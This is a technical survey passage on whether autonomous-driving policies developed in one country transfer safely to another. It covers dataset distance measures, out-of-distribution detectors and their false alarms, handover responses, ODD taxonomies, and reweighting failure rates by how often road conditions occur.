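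Suppose that a developer in San Francisco wants to deploy a policy in London. The developer trains a classifier to tell the two cities apart and tests it on 10,000 new frames from each. It assigns 400 of the 20,000 frames to the wrong city, so e is 0.02 and the proxy distance is 2(1 − 0.04) = 1.92, out of a possible 2. If the policy's error in San Francisco is 1%, putting the proxy into the bound gives

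target error ≤ 0.01 + 0.96 + λ = 0.97 + λ.

Even if λ were zero, the bound would only rule out error rates above 97%, while random guessing between two answers would be wrong half the time. For the right-hand side to be 5% or less, with λ still zero, the classifier would have to be wrong on at least 48% of frames. That might happen with two random halves of the San Francisco recordings, but almost certainly not with recordings from two cities on different continents.

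The inequality isn't a guaranteed bound when it uses the proxy. Ben-David and colleagues explain that the trained classifier may not be the best possible one, so the proxy may underestimate the divergence it approximates. That divergence is no larger than the one in the theorem, which concerns disagreements between pairs of models. The true right-hand side could therefore be above 0.97, and computing it exactly is impractical even for simple linear models.

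A classifier may separate the cities by their buses, number plates, evening light or the side on which traffic drives. The proxy doesn't show which of these it used, or whether they affect the policy's driving. If every London frame had one faulty pixel in the same corner, a classifier could separate the cities perfectly and the distance would be 2, although the pixel might have no effect on the driving. Between Yonkers and New York City the distance is 0, yet the policy from Yonkers runs red lights in New York City. The distance between two countries therefore doesn't show how dangerous it is to move a policy from one to the other.

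The proxy can still be useful for ranking. Ben-David and colleagues trained models on reviews of books, DVDs, electronics and kitchenware, and tested them on reviews of clothing. Error was higher when the training products were more distant from clothing. For books and DVDs, the distance was too large for the bound to guarantee anything better than guessing, but the approximate bound and the measured error still followed similar curves. This suggests that a developer could measure how error grows with distance and use the results to set a limit.

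### Early attempts to set a limit

*SafeML* (Aslansefat, Sorokos and colleagues, 2020) proposed a method for estimating a classifier's accuracy in use, when the correct answers are unknown. The system stores the statistics of its training data, then collects a batch of new inputs and computes how far they are from that data, using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov, Wasserstein or a similar distance. If the distance is small, the system carries on. If it is large, the system switches to another method or asks a person to take over. The paper uses a self-driving car as an illustration, but it tested the method on three artificial datasets with two features each and on simulated computer-network traffic that included cyberattacks.

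On one of the artificial datasets, a simple linear classifier was right only 51% of the time in its worst test, little better than guessing. The estimate from the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance was 77%, and the estimate from a combination of the Wasserstein distance and another measure was 99%. For a stronger classifier, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov estimate was 93% when the true figure was over 99%. The estimates were far too high for the failing classifier, which is the worst case for a safety monitor. Aslansefat and colleagues acknowledge a different weakness, which is that some models cope well with some shift, so a large distance need not mean low accuracy.

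Sikar and Garcez (2024), in *Evaluation of autonomous systems under data distribution shifts*, looked for a limit in a task closer to driving. They trained networks to steer a car around simulated roads built with a game engine, then darkened or brightened the images by adding the same number, from −120 to +120, to every pixel value (0 to 255). The networks made about 10.4 million steering predictions. At a shift of +120 the network was clearly no longer steering, and at +80 it could barely follow the correct steering angle. Sikar and Garcez treated shifts between −40 and +40 as safe.

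They then translated this range into a distance. If P(x) and Q(x) are the shares of pixels with value x in two images, the overlap of their histograms is

overlap = Σ min( P(x), Q(x) ),

which is 1 for identical histograms and 0 for histograms with nothing in common. They proposed that the system should hand over to a human when the overlap between a camera image and a random training image is not above 0.40. For two other measures they set limits of 0.60 (relative entropy) and 0.30 (Bhattacharyya distance).

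The overlap limit is hard to apply even in the simulation. Sikar and Garcez list 20 random pairs of frames. In 6 of them, a brightness shift of +40, which they consider safe, pushes the overlap below 0.40. The system would therefore hand over control unnecessarily quite often, depending on which training image it used. The limit does exclude all the listed pairs with a shift of +80 or −80.

A limit derived from brightness also doesn't clearly apply to other differences. Mirroring every frame would leave the overlap unchanged, while repainting the buildings might reduce it below 0.40 without affecting the steering. The test could not show whether small steering errors would accumulate until the car left the road, because the networks' predictions didn't influence the next image. The experiment shows how to find a limit for one kind of change, but a developer would have to repeat it for every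 other kind that matters.

### German and American motorways

*Validating Machine Learning-based Highly Automated Driving Functions by Diversity* (De Candido, 2023), a doctoral thesis at the Technical University of Munich, compares highD, a set of real vehicle trajectories from German motorways, with NGSIM, a similar set from the United States. De Candido converted the American data to metric units and reduced the German data from 25 to 10 measurements per second. Each example covered six seconds and described a vehicle by ten features: its speed and acceleration along and across the road, and its distances to six neighbouring vehicles.

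Vehicles in the German data drove faster on average, and those in the American data drove closer together. A classifier correctly identified the dataset 97.25% of the time, which gives a proxy distance of 2(1 − 2 × 0.0275) = 1.89. When De Candido split either dataset in two and trained a classifier to separate the halves, it was right only about half the time. A statistical test with the MMD found a difference between the countries that would be very unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.001), but no significant difference within either dataset. However, a p-value doesn't measure distance, because with enough data such a test can detect a difference far too small to matter.

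De Candido then trained ten networks of different designs to predict from three seconds of data whether a vehicle would change lanes, in which direction and how soon. Almost all the networks trained on German data were right more than 95% of the time on other German data. On American data they were right less than 35% of the time, and the average drop in accuracy was 72%. The average drop was 25% for networks trained on American data and tested on German data.

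The proxy distance is 1.89 in both directions, so it can't account for this difference. The amount of data probably explains part of it. After De Candido balanced the numbers of left changes, right changes and vehicles staying in lane, there were 6,822 German examples and only 1,500 American ones. The networks trained on the American data were not very accurate even on American data, so their accuracy had less room to fall.

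One also cannot attribute the whole loss to the change of country. According to an overview in Westny, Axelsson and colleagues (2026), *Unveiling Transferability in Trajectory Prediction via Latent Scene Embeddings*, NGSIM's two datasets came out in 2006 and 2007 and were recorded with static cameras, while highD came out in 2018 and was recorded with drones. The time of day and the distance from an on-ramp can also change such data, according to the thesis. In *Beyond In-Distribution Performance*, Yao, Goehring and Reichardt (2025) trained three models on Waymo's public trajectory data and tested them on Argoverse 2, another American dataset, and all three generalised poorly.

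### Whether distance predicts the loss abroad

Westny and colleagues ran the largest test so far of whether a distance can predict such losses. They trained a movement-prediction model on each of 24 trajectory datasets from several countries, then tested it on the other 23 without further training. For each of the 552 resulting pairs, they took the best of six predicted paths and measured its average error over three seconds.

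To compute the distances, they trained a separate network on all 24 datasets to describe each scene by 32 numbers. They summarised each dataset by the mean and covariance of these numbers, and then computed the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the target data P from the training data Q:

KL(P ‖ Q) = average over P of log( P(x) / Q(x) ).

This measure becomes large if the target contains scenes that are very rare in the training data. Its value usually changes when P and Q swap places, so it can reflect the fact that a model may transfer well in one direction and badly in the other.

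The KL divergence had a rank correlation of 0.81 with the prediction error, where 1 would mean that sorting the pairs by distance also sorts them by error. On the same 32 numbers, the Wasserstein distance reached 0.48 and the MMD 0.41. The ratio of average speeds in the two datasets, which needs no neural network, reached 0.62. The choice of formula can matter as much as the choice of features, and comparing average speeds is a useful check on any complicated distance.

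It is unclear whether the correlation of 0.81 would hold for a change of country. Westny and colleagues report it for all pairs of datasets together, not separately for those that cross a border. Their datasets range from pedestrians in Cyprus to vehicles on German motorways, and the pedestrian datasets are very far from most of the others. A measure can achieve a high correlation largely by showing that a model of pedestrians will predict cars badly, which is easier than ranking Germany, Britain and Japan for the same car.

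The distances only partly followed national borders. Three datasets from German motorways overlapped, which may reflect regional driving habits. But AD4CHE, a Chinese highway dataset, fell into the same group as the two American recordings that make up NGSIM. Westny and colleagues suggest that the three share patterns of behaviour or traffic flow. If so, some of the distance between highD and NGSIM may come from how busy the roads were.

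Another result suggests that the measure is not very sensitive to which side of the road traffic uses. The nuScenes dataset comes from Boston and from Singapore, where traffic keeps left, whereas Waymo's data is entirely American. The KL divergence of nuScenes from the Waymo data was only 358, against 36,602 in the other direction. If left-hand traffic affected this distance much, the first number would probably be larger. The side of the road may matter little to a model that predicts the paths of other vehicles, because it receives their past movements and often a map, but it does matter to a policy that has to choose a lane.

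Demmler, Häringer and colleagues (2025) compare two countries more cleanly in *Beyond Features*. They recorded traffic around Stuttgart in Germany and Sunnyvale in California with their own test vehicles and processed all the recordings the same way. They then trained the same prediction model on data from one location or both. The errors below are average distances in metres for the best of six predicted paths over six seconds.

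| Training data | Error in Stuttgart | Error in Sunnyvale |
|---|---|---|
| Stuttgart | 0.50 | 0.39 |
| Sunnyvale | 0.93 | 0.43 |
| Both | 0.49 | 0.35 |

The model trained on data from Stuttgart predicted traffic in Sunnyvale slightly better than the local model did, whereas the model trained on data from Sunnyvale had almost twice the local model's error in Stuttgart. A symmetric distance, such as the Wasserstein distance, the MMD or the classifier proxy, cannot show this difference because it has the same value in both directions. Demmler and colleagues attribute the result to the larger and more varied Stuttgart dataset. The amount and variety of training data can therefore outweigh the difference between the countries, at least for predicting other vehicles' movements.

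Their comparison with Argoverse 2 shows the effect of missing variety. A model trained on Argoverse 2, which contains few roundabouts, struggled to keep its predictions on the road at a roundabout in the German and American test data. A developer could not have learned from an average distance between the datasets that roundabouts were the problem.

Differences in dataset size can also create a misleading correlation between distance and error. Li and colleagues trained prediction models on their four road layouts one after another, in all 24 possible orders. For each order, they calculated how much the Wasserstein distance changed from the first transition to the last, and found that this change was related to the models' errors. But the change mostly reflected when the models were trained on urban merges, the smallest of the four datasets. Models that started with urban merges did badly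 because they had too little data to learn from. Tests of whether distance predicts performance loss abroad should therefore use datasets of equal size, because otherwise errors caused by too little data may be attributed to distance.

These correlations all concern models that predict the movements of road users, and there is less evidence from abroad on systems that plan the car's own path. *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* (2026) reports a test of SparseDrive, an end-to-end network, trained only on the Boston part of nuScenes. The test compared its planned paths with recorded driving, so its mistakes didn't affect its later inputs. The average distance between the planned and recorded paths was 0.61 m in Boston. In three districts of Singapore, it was 1.06 m (One-North), 1.08 m (Queenstown) and 1.32 m (Holland Village).

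The planned paths led to collisions in 0.01% of cases in Boston, 0.10% in Queenstown, 0.45% in One-North and 0.51% in Holland Village. Queenstown and One-North have the same traffic law and almost the same path error, but the collision rate in One-North was more than four times as high. A single distance between the United States and Singapore could not have predicted both collision rates.

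## Recognising a single unfamiliar scene while driving

A distance between two countries is an average over many scenes, so a rare scene hardly affects it, however strange the scene is. Suppose that 9,999 of every 10,000 scenes in the target country look just like scenes from the source country and occur in the same proportions. The remaining one shows something absent from the development data, such as a kangaroo about to jump into the road. The total variation distance between the two countries is only 0.0001, on a scale from 0 to 1.

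Suppose that the policy makes a dangerous error in one ordinary scene in a million, but in one kangaroo scene in ten. In 10 million scenes abroad, 1,000 of them with kangaroos, it makes about 10 dangerous errors in ordinary scenes and 100 in kangaroo scenes. The policy is eleven times as dangerous abroad as at home, and kangaroos account for 91% of the risk. The KL divergence would be infinite here, as it is whenever the target contains something that never occurs in the source, but it would also be infinite if the only new thing were the colour of the postboxes.

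Out-of-distribution detection means recognising, while driving, that a single input is unlike the development data. A detector scores each input and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. The car can then react to the kangaroo even though it did not show up in any comparison of the two countries.

### How detectors score a scene

A widely used score comes from Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*. It applies to networks that sort images into classes, such as "car" and "pedestrian". Let f(x) be the features that the network computes just before its final layer, μ_c the average features of the training images in class c, and Σ the covariance matrix, which records how much the features vary within a class and how they vary together. The squared Mahalanobis distance from an input x to the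 nearest class is

D²(x) = min over c of (f(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_c).

With a single feature, D is the number of standard deviations between the input and the nearest class average. With several features, a departure from the average counts for more in a feature that normally varies little. If two unrelated features have standard deviations of 1 and 10, a departure of 5 adds 25 to D² in the first and 0.25 in the second. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a framework for comparing detectors, notes that the formula works best when the training features form a roughly elliptical cloud. A policy that plans paths has no classes, so its developer would have to fit one or more such clouds to all the training scenes.

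A second method trains several networks on the same driving data from different random starting weights. The networks tend to agree on familiar scenes, but nothing in their training forces them to agree on unfamiliar ones. Filos, Tigas and colleagues (2020), in *Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?*, applied this idea to planning. In their system, each network k estimates how likely a human expert would be to drive path y in scene x, written q_k(y | x). The uncertainty about a path is

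u(y) = variance over k of log q_k(y | x).

If three networks assign a path log-likelihoods of −1.9, −2.0 and −2.1, the variance is below 0.01. If they assign it −2, −4 and −9, the variance is 8.7, and the system should treat the path with caution even though one network rates it highly. One version of the planner therefore scores each path by the lowest log-likelihood from any network and chooses the path with the highest score.

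Filos and colleagues trained their networks in one town of the CARLA driving simulator, then tested them on roundabouts, hills and unusually angled turns, none of which occurred in training. Two earlier methods had completed nearly every trip in a second simulated town, but they completed only 8% and 20% of the roundabout trips without an infraction. The cautious planner had the best result on roundabouts, at 42%, and completed 87% of the trips with unusual turns and 88% of those with hills.

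To test detection, they collected 50 scenes that ended in a crash for each model and examined the uncertainty four seconds before the crash. Disagreement between networks was a useful warning, but the likelihood from a single network was not. When the uncertainty passes a threshold, their system can prompt a human driver to take over. They proposed setting this threshold by the share of dangerous scenes that the detector is allowed to miss, without fixing the rate of false alarms.

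Reconstruction detectors use a network that compresses each image and then tries to rebuild it. Because the network is trained only on familiar images, it should rebuild unfamiliar ones badly. Sämann and Gross (2023), in *Online Out-of-Domain Detection for Automated Driving*, trained one on 2,392 computer-generated street images at dawn and tested it on dawn, night, fog, rain and other conditions. On single images, the reconstruction errors for dawn overlapped with those for the other conditions. The overlap disappeared when they averaged the error over 50 images, or ten seconds of driving. But a car at 50 km/h covers almost 140 metres in ten seconds, and the average would dilute the error from an animal visible for only two seconds. Averaging therefore suits lasting changes, such as nightfall, better than sudden ones.

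A density detector fits a probability distribution to the training data and raises an alarm when an input has a low probability under that distribution. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) found in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that a more accurate distribution does not necessarily give a better detector. When they deliberately made one such model fit its training data less well, its detection of unfamiliar images steadily improved. They explain that a detector has to determine whether an input is more probable under some other distribution, and that a low probability under the training distribution does not show this.

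### False alarms in a new country

Because strange scenes are rare, even a good detector produces mostly false alarms. Suppose a detector catches 95% of kangaroo scenes and gives a false alarm in 1% of ordinary ones. In 10 million scenes, 1,000 of them with kangaroos, it would raise 950 correct alarms and almost 100,000 false ones, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred would be correct. Researchers often report results at a setting that allows more false alarms, where the detector accepts 95% of familiar inputs. At that setting, Lee and colleagues' method detected 91% of the photographs from an unrelated dataset, compared with 46% for the best earlier method. But in a car that checks ten images a second, rejecting 5% of familiar images would mean a false alarm every two seconds on average.

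Filtering a monitor's output over time can reduce false alarms. *LSRE* (2025) presents a monitor for risky situations and tests it on 30 minutes of normal driving in CARLA, where every alarm was false by design. The monitor gave false alarms in 8.29% of frames, or about two and a half minutes in total. A filter that ignored brief fluctuations cut this to 0.98%, or about 18 seconds. This was routine simulated driving, and a new country is likely to be harder for the monitor.

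*Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection Performance on Autonomous Driving Datasets* (Henriksson, Berger and colleagues, 2023) shows how much harder it can be. The study used three networks that label every pixel as road, person, car and so on. They were trained on Cityscapes, a collection of street images mostly from German cities. A Mahalanobis detector then rejected doubtful pixels until the error on the remaining ones fell to 15%. The table shows the share of pixels that remained.

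| Test images | Pixels kept, range across the three networks |
|---|---|
| Cityscapes, new German cities | 98–99% |
| KITTI-360, Karlsruhe, Germany (validation set) | 46–93% |
| A2D2, south-eastern Germany | 0.01–43% |
| BDD100K, United States | 0.06–0.6% |
| BDD100K, Israel | 0.01–0.2% |

On images from the United States and Israel, the detector would have had to reject almost everything. That would be useless on the road, although it does show developers that the network isn't ready for those images. A working detector would probably do even worse, because Henriksson and colleagues scaled the thresholds to each image, which they consider infeasible while driving.

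The country is unlikely to be the whole cause. Two of the three networks also failed almost completely on A2D2, which Audi recorded in Germany. Henriksson and colleagues point to differences in cameras, viewpoints and labelling. A road-damage detector in *A Semantic Observer Layer for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) had a similar problem. Its normal images came from Cityscapes and its images of damaged roads came from another dataset. It told the two groups apart almost perfectly, but largely by camera, location and recording conditions. It also gave false alarms on lane markings.

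It makes sense to refit the detector on footage from the target country only after training or testing the policy on the same scenes. Refitting it earlier could stop most of the alarms, but the policy would be unchanged, and the detector would no longer flag scenes that the policy had never trained on, which are the ones it is meant to flag.

### The kangaroo and the unsigned junction

A kangaroo should trigger a car's alarm for unfamiliar scenes, but it may not. Li, Lu and colleagues trained a network to distinguish aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. The Mahalanobis distance ranked a random dog as stranger than a random familiar image only 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Training had not required the network to learn the features that separate dogs from cats. In the same way, a network trained to tell pedestrians from cyclists and cars may represent a kangaroo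 much as it represents a pedestrian. The car might then brake correctly without an alarm, though it could still misjudge where the animal will jump. *2COOOL* (2025), a workshop on unexpected road hazards, describes detecting such objects as far from solved, even on ordinary city streets.

Collecting more data at home does not necessarily help. Li, Lu and colleagues found that disagreement-based detection gets worse as familiar training data grows, because the models become more certain everywhere, including where they are wrong. A developer with millions of hours of driving from one country could therefore have an ensemble whose models confidently agree about a scene from another.

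An unfamiliar sign is a similar case. The detector can react to it only if the network's features distinguish it from the signs the network was trained on. Even then, the alarm doesn't provide the sign's meaning, and the car can't obey the sign without it.

A changed priority rule is harder to detect, because the scene may contain nothing unusual. Suppose a policy developed in Britain, and since retrained to keep to the right, is driving towards a junction without signs in a residential street in Munich. Another car is coming from the right, and German law requires the policy's car to give way. The street, the junction and the other car all resemble scenes in the training data, so the Mahalanobis distance is small and the reconstruction is good. The networks in an ensemble also agree, because they all learned from drivers who had no general duty to yield to the right, so the policy's car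 drives on without an alarm.

These detectors, like a distance between image datasets, use only the inputs, so no improvement to them can reveal a pure concept shift, where only the right answers for those inputs change. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) reports experiments with this kind of shift in automated risk decisions, in which every monitoring measure stayed at exactly zero.

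Novelty can also be a poor guide to errors when the rules stay the same. Advani, Hogale and Kumar (2026), in *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving*, tested this on VAD, an end-to-end planning network. They counted a plan as a failure if it was on average more than 2 metres from the human driver's path or caused a collision that the human path avoided. VAD failed in 31% of frames. The camera features were more novel in a random failure than in a random success 50% of the time, no better than guessing, and VAD's bird's-eye view was more novel 53% of the time. A monitor trained on examples of failure, using only the car's own motion, the route command and the planned path, scored the failure higher 90% of the time.

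This result favours monitors that learn from known failures over novelty detectors. But many of the failures may be harmless differences in speed, because after three seconds VAD's planned position was more than a metre ahead of or behind the human driver's in 79% of frames. Advani and colleagues also tested the monitor on the same dataset that supplied the failures it learned from, so in a new country it might miss kinds of failure that had never occurred at home. Novelty detection did better on their other task, drawing lane maps, where the best novelty score reached 73% and a monitor of the network's output reached 83%.

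Another approach is to judge the car's action. *Action-Conditioned VLM Monitoring for Autonomous Vehicle Semantic Anomalies* (Adejumo, Ankalkope and colleagues, 2026) tests a monitor built on a vision-language model, which can answer questions about video. The model is given the first part of a clip and asked what the scene requires, and the monitor compares its answer with what the car did. For example, driving past a stop sign printed on a billboard is normal, while braking for it is an error. On 235 computer-generated clips, the monitor detected 77% of the wrong actions and gave false alarms on 12% of the right ones. It was much better at detecting needless reactions than missed hazards. The paper gives separate figures for one variant, which caught 65 of 70 needless reactions but only 19 of 40 missed hazards.

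Such a monitor could in principle detect a failure to yield to the right, if the language model correctly applied German law to the junction. Adejumo and colleagues did not test this, and they say their comparison does not check compliance with any particular country's traffic law. The variant took a median of 47 seconds per clip on a data-centre processor, which is too slow to prevent a crash, so for now the method is better suited to reviewing recordings.

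### After the alarm

The simplest response to an unfamiliar scene is to slow down. Slowing from 50 to 30 km/h shortens the braking distance by almost two thirds and gives the system more time to interpret the scene. It also lengthens the journey, and slowing suddenly on a motorway can cause a rear-end collision. Henriksson and colleagues recommend proceeding with caution when the detector rejects a prediction, and they note that rejecting it does not remove the hazard.

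Stopping at the roadside avoids further driving in unfamiliar conditions, but the car must first find and reach a safe place, using perception and planning that the alarm indicates may be unreliable. A car that stops in a tunnel or on a level crossing may be in more danger than one that continues. Sämann and Gross suggest switching to a backup network with different training data or sensors, or to an emergency mode that ends the trip as soon as possible. Different sensors alone are not enough, because a backup trained on data from the same country may also fail to recognise kangaroos.

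A handover works only if the driver is awake and ready to take control. At 50 km/h, a four-second warning gives the driver 56 metres to look up, understand the situation and act. *LSRE* warns that excessive alarms can cause needless slowing and lead drivers to disengage the system. Drivers may also learn from false alarms to ignore correct ones.

A remote operator can help a driverless car, but this requires staff and a reliable connection. If each of 1,000 cars sends one help request an hour and each request takes two minutes, about 33 operators are busy at any time. At the filtered false-alarm rate in *LSRE*, each car would send 35 requests an hour if every false alarm lasted one second. Those requests would take 70 minutes of operator time, so each car would need more than one operator. The operator also has to know the traffic law where the car is.

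### Detectors in a safety case

*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) surveys what out-of-distribution detection can contribute to a safety case. During development, a detector can help show whether the training and test data cover the declared ODD, and can point to conditions that the model has learned poorly. On the road, it can check that the assumptions behind the safety case still hold, and its alarms can prompt the developer to retrain the model and revise the safety argument.

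The survey distinguishes two situations that may produce the same alarm. A Chinese traffic sign lies outside the operational design domain (ODD) of a car developed for Europe, so the safety case never covered it. The developer has to extend both the ODD and the safety case, or keep the car out of places with such signs. A rare European sign lies inside the ODD, but the model may not have learned it from a handful of examples. The developer then has to improve the data but can leave the ODD as it is.

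Hodge and colleagues criticise studies that equate "unfamiliar" with "unsafe". A car may drive safely through an unfamiliar scene, although its safety case gives no assurance that it will, and a familiar scene can be dangerous if the specification or the training was incomplete. They cite an indoor robot that has seen only white ceilings. It should work normally under a black one, but many neural networks become highly uncertain there. A car abroad will meet many similarly irrelevant differences, such as unfamiliar house fronts, number plates and buses. An ideal detector would ignore these and react only to what matters for driving.

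The survey recommends stating measurable requirements, such as a maximum rate of false alarms at a given rate of detection. These requirements should also include the permitted delay. *Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees* (2026) describes a method that raises an alarm when it detects a change in a model's prediction errors over time. Lengthening the average interval between false alarms then usually lengthens the delay before a real one. Hodge and colleagues found that very few papers report how long their detectors take to run, and even fewer report the longest time they might take.

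A developer can measure false alarms in the target country by driving there with a safety driver. The detection rate is harder to establish because it depends on which unfamiliar things the car will meet. A rate measured with kangaroos may not hold for emus, whose features could be quite different.

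## Comparing countries by a list of road conditions

Engineers preparing a safety case often describe both countries using the same list of road types, junctions, signs, weather and road users. They then look for items that are common in the target country but rare or missing in the development data. For example, before sending a car to Australia, a developer can search the recordings for large wild animals. Unlike a statistical distance, this comparison shows which conditions differ, and the list can include traffic rules.

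### The standard vocabularies

The main international vocabulary for operating conditions is ISO 34503, published by the International Organization for Standardization as *Road Vehicles* (2023). It sorts conditions into scenery (everything fixed in place, such as lanes, junctions and signs), environmental conditions (weather, light and data connections) and dynamic elements (traffic and the automated vehicle itself). Each group contains finer entries, and several of these matter when a policy moves between countries, including the direction of travel, the language on signs and the region or state. Anyone who uses local names for roads has to define them, so that a reader can match "Autobahn" with "motorway".

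The standard recommends comparing the ODD before deployment with the "target operational domain", its term for where the system will drive. It also states that no ODD definition will cover everything in a real place, so the car needs a way to reach safety when it meets something outside the definition.

Much of this vocabulary comes from PAS 1883, a British specification that Khastgir wrote for the British Standards Institution (BSI), published as *Operational Design Domain (ODD) taxonomy for an automated driving system (ADS)* (2020). BSI's *Operational design domain* (2025), a guide to applying the ISO standard, has since replaced it. The 2020 text lists five kinds of roundabout (normal, compact, double, large and mini), each with or without signals. A developer who declares a general entry must also comply with everything listed under it. If the Munich developer who wants to sell cars in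 Birmingham declared "roundabouts", they would therefore be responsible for mini-roundabouts too, and would have a reason to look for them in the data. The sample checklist also has separate lines for left-hand and right-hand traffic, so the developer would have to change the declaration for Birmingham.

The checklist would still miss some differences. Khastgir classifies intersections by shape, such as T-junction or crossroads, and has no entry for who must give way. An unsigned crossroads in Munich therefore gets the same description as one in Birmingham, although the priority rules differ. Both standards let developers add entries, and a developer moving to a new country should add that country's traffic rules, taken directly from the law.

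Both standards treat all attributes as equally important, so counting the differences between two countries would give cobblestones as much weight as the side of the road that traffic drives on. A simple checklist also cannot easily express a condition such as "motorways, but only when it is not raining". Khastgir suggests writing such conditions as sentences.

### Checking the data against the list

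*Sufficiency of training data* (Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson), guidance published by the University of York, lists four properties that a dataset should have. It should be relevant to the place where the system will operate, which a dataset with only German road signs would not be if the system were meant for British roads. It should be complete, containing suitable combinations of conditions in suitable proportions. It should also be balanced, for instance between classes of object, and accurately measured and labelled. The dataset of German signs could still be balanced and accurate, because neither property depends on how well the data match the target country.

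Completeness is harder to check than relevance because conditions combine. *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a large driving dataset in which 4% of the data is from rural roads, 9% from night-time and 5% from snow or ice. Each share looks adequate alone. But a policy deployed in northern Norway would have to handle snowy rural roads at night, and if the three conditions were independent, that combination would make up only 0.018% of the data, or about 11 minutes in 1,000 hours.

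A developer can do much of the counting of fixed road features from a map. In *Towards Safer Cities*, Kroth, Martinez and Peters (2026) matched the GPS positions in two driving datasets with OpenStreetMap, a map maintained by volunteers. They found four roundabouts in nuScenes (three in Boston and one in Singapore) and ten in TruckScenes, which comes from Bavaria. Within 10 km of the centre of Darmstadt, Germany, they found 33 roundabouts open to trucks and 49 tram crossings. They were deciding where to record new data, but a developer could make the same comparison for a target country before driving there.

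A map shows that a roundabout exists but not how often cars use it, and volunteers' entries may be out of date. Kroth and colleagues note that roadworks are hard to find in both maps and datasets. Maps also don't record how closely drivers follow each other or whether they stop for pedestrians.

A developer can also search the recordings for situations. Braat, Buermann and colleagues (2025), in *What Did I Learn?*, did this with part of nuPlan, a driving dataset, using scenes from Boston and Singapore. They turned each scene into a graph that links vehicles to the lanes and crossings around them, then searched the graphs for nine patterns, such as entering a roundabout or approaching a pedestrian crossing. If a combination of patterns occurs c times in the training data, and the developer considers n examples enough, then

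coverage = min(n, c) / n.

The score is coverage multiplied by (1 − complexity). Complexity runs from 0 to 1 and depends on obstacles, nearby traffic and the variety of things in the scene. With 200 examples where 1,000 would be enough, coverage is 0.2, and a complexity of 0.5 brings the score to 0.1. The score correlated with how well a trained planner performed.

Counting pattern matches cannot reveal gaps in coverage that the patterns don't describe. None of the nine patterns specifies which side of the road traffic uses, so a clockwise roundabout in Singapore and an anticlockwise one in Boston match the same pattern. A developer who pooled data from the two cities would therefore overestimate the coverage of both.

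### Counting samples in boxes

Some conditions are numbers, such as speed, rainfall or the radius of a bend. To measure coverage for these, the developer can scale every feature to run from 0 to 1, draw a box around each recorded sample and count how many others fall inside. A low count marks a thinly covered region. If the dataset has n samples and d features, a box that would hold x samples under an even spread has sides of length

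l = (x / n)^(1/d).

With a million samples, a box that holds ten of them covers 0.3% of each feature's range if there are two features and 32% if there are ten. If speeds run from 0 to 130 km/h, 32% is about 41 km/h, so the box may group a car park and a city street as the same condition. The method therefore suits a few well-chosen features and is of little use for raw pixels.

The developer can also search for large boxes that contain no samples. The search starts at a random point and expands a box in every direction until it reaches recorded data, then repeats from other points. It might find that the dataset has no driving above 90 km/h in rain heavier than 10 mm an hour. If people drive like that in the target country, the developer has found a support gap and can describe it in one sentence. Many empty boxes are harmless because they cover driving that nobody does, such as going through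 a car park at 130 km/h.

The boxes can also show that some conditions are more common in one country than in the other. If a box contains 20% of the samples from the development country but 60% of those from the target country, the policy will spend a much larger share of its time in those conditions after deployment than it did during development.

### From frequencies to expected failures

A change in how often a road condition occurs matters most where the policy performs badly. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) proposes attaching a probability to every entry in the list, and illustrates why with a program that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. A tester with 900 cats and 100 dogs measures an accuracy of 94%, while a tester with 100 cats and 900 dogs measures 86%. Germany has about three dogs for every four cats, so the accuracy there would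 be 90.7%. Either tester could have calculated this figure by reweighting their results to match the German ratio.

The same calculation works for driving. Suppose a policy drives in only three road conditions, and tests in its home country have measured how often it fails in each.

| Condition | Failures per 1,000 km | Share of distance, source country | Share of distance, target country |
|---|---|---|---|
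| Motorways | 0.1 | 70% | 40% |
| Signalled junctions | 1 | 29% | 45% |
| Unmarked junctions | 8 | 1% | 15% |

The expected number of failures per 1,000 km is

source: 0.70 × 0.1 + 0.29 × 1 + 0.01 × 8 = 0.44

target: 0.40 × 0.1 + 0.45 × 1 + 0.15 × 8 = 1.69.

The policy would fail almost four times as often abroad, even though it handles each road condition as well as it does at home. Unmarked junctions cause 18% of the failures at home and 71% abroad. Halving the failure rate at these junctions would reduce the total by only 0.04 at home but by 0.60 abroad.

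The prediction is uncertain because the failure rate at unmarked junctions is estimated from few failures. In 100,000 km of testing at home, the policy would cover only 1,000 km at these junctions and fail about eight times. Eight failures give a 95% confidence interval of about 3.5 to 15.8 failures per 1,000 km. Even if the other two rates are exactly right, the total failure rate could be anywhere from 0.39 to 0.52 per 1,000 km at home and from 1.0 to 2.9 abroad.

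The calculation also assumes that each failure rate is the same in both countries, which may be false if their traffic rules differ. For example, if the target country uses priority to the right and the policy has never learned that rule, the failure rate at unmarked junctions might rise from 8 to 40, which would bring the total to 6.49.

The rate can also change without any difference in the law, because a category may include junctions with different failure rates. Suppose the policy fails 4 times per 1,000 km at quiet unmarked junctions and 20 times at busy ones. If three quarters of the driving at unmarked junctions is at quiet ones, the average is 8. If three quarters is at busy ones, the average is 16, and the total abroad becomes 2.89. The developer could solve this problem by splitting the category in two, but would have to know that traffic density matters.

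A short trial in the target country can test the assumption where it matters most. With a safety driver on board, the policy could cover 500 km at unmarked junctions, where a rate of 8 failures per 1,000 km would produce four failures on average. At that rate, twelve or more failures would occur in only about one in a thousand such trials, so that result would be strong evidence that the rate had changed.

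### Network Generalization Prediction

O'Brien, Medoff and colleagues (2021), in *Network Generalization Prediction for Safety Critical Tasks in Novel Operating Domains*, applied this kind of reweighting to a real neural network. If g(c) is the network's average error in context c, measured at home, and p_target(c) is how often that context occurs in the new place, then

predicted error = Σ p_target(c) × g(c).

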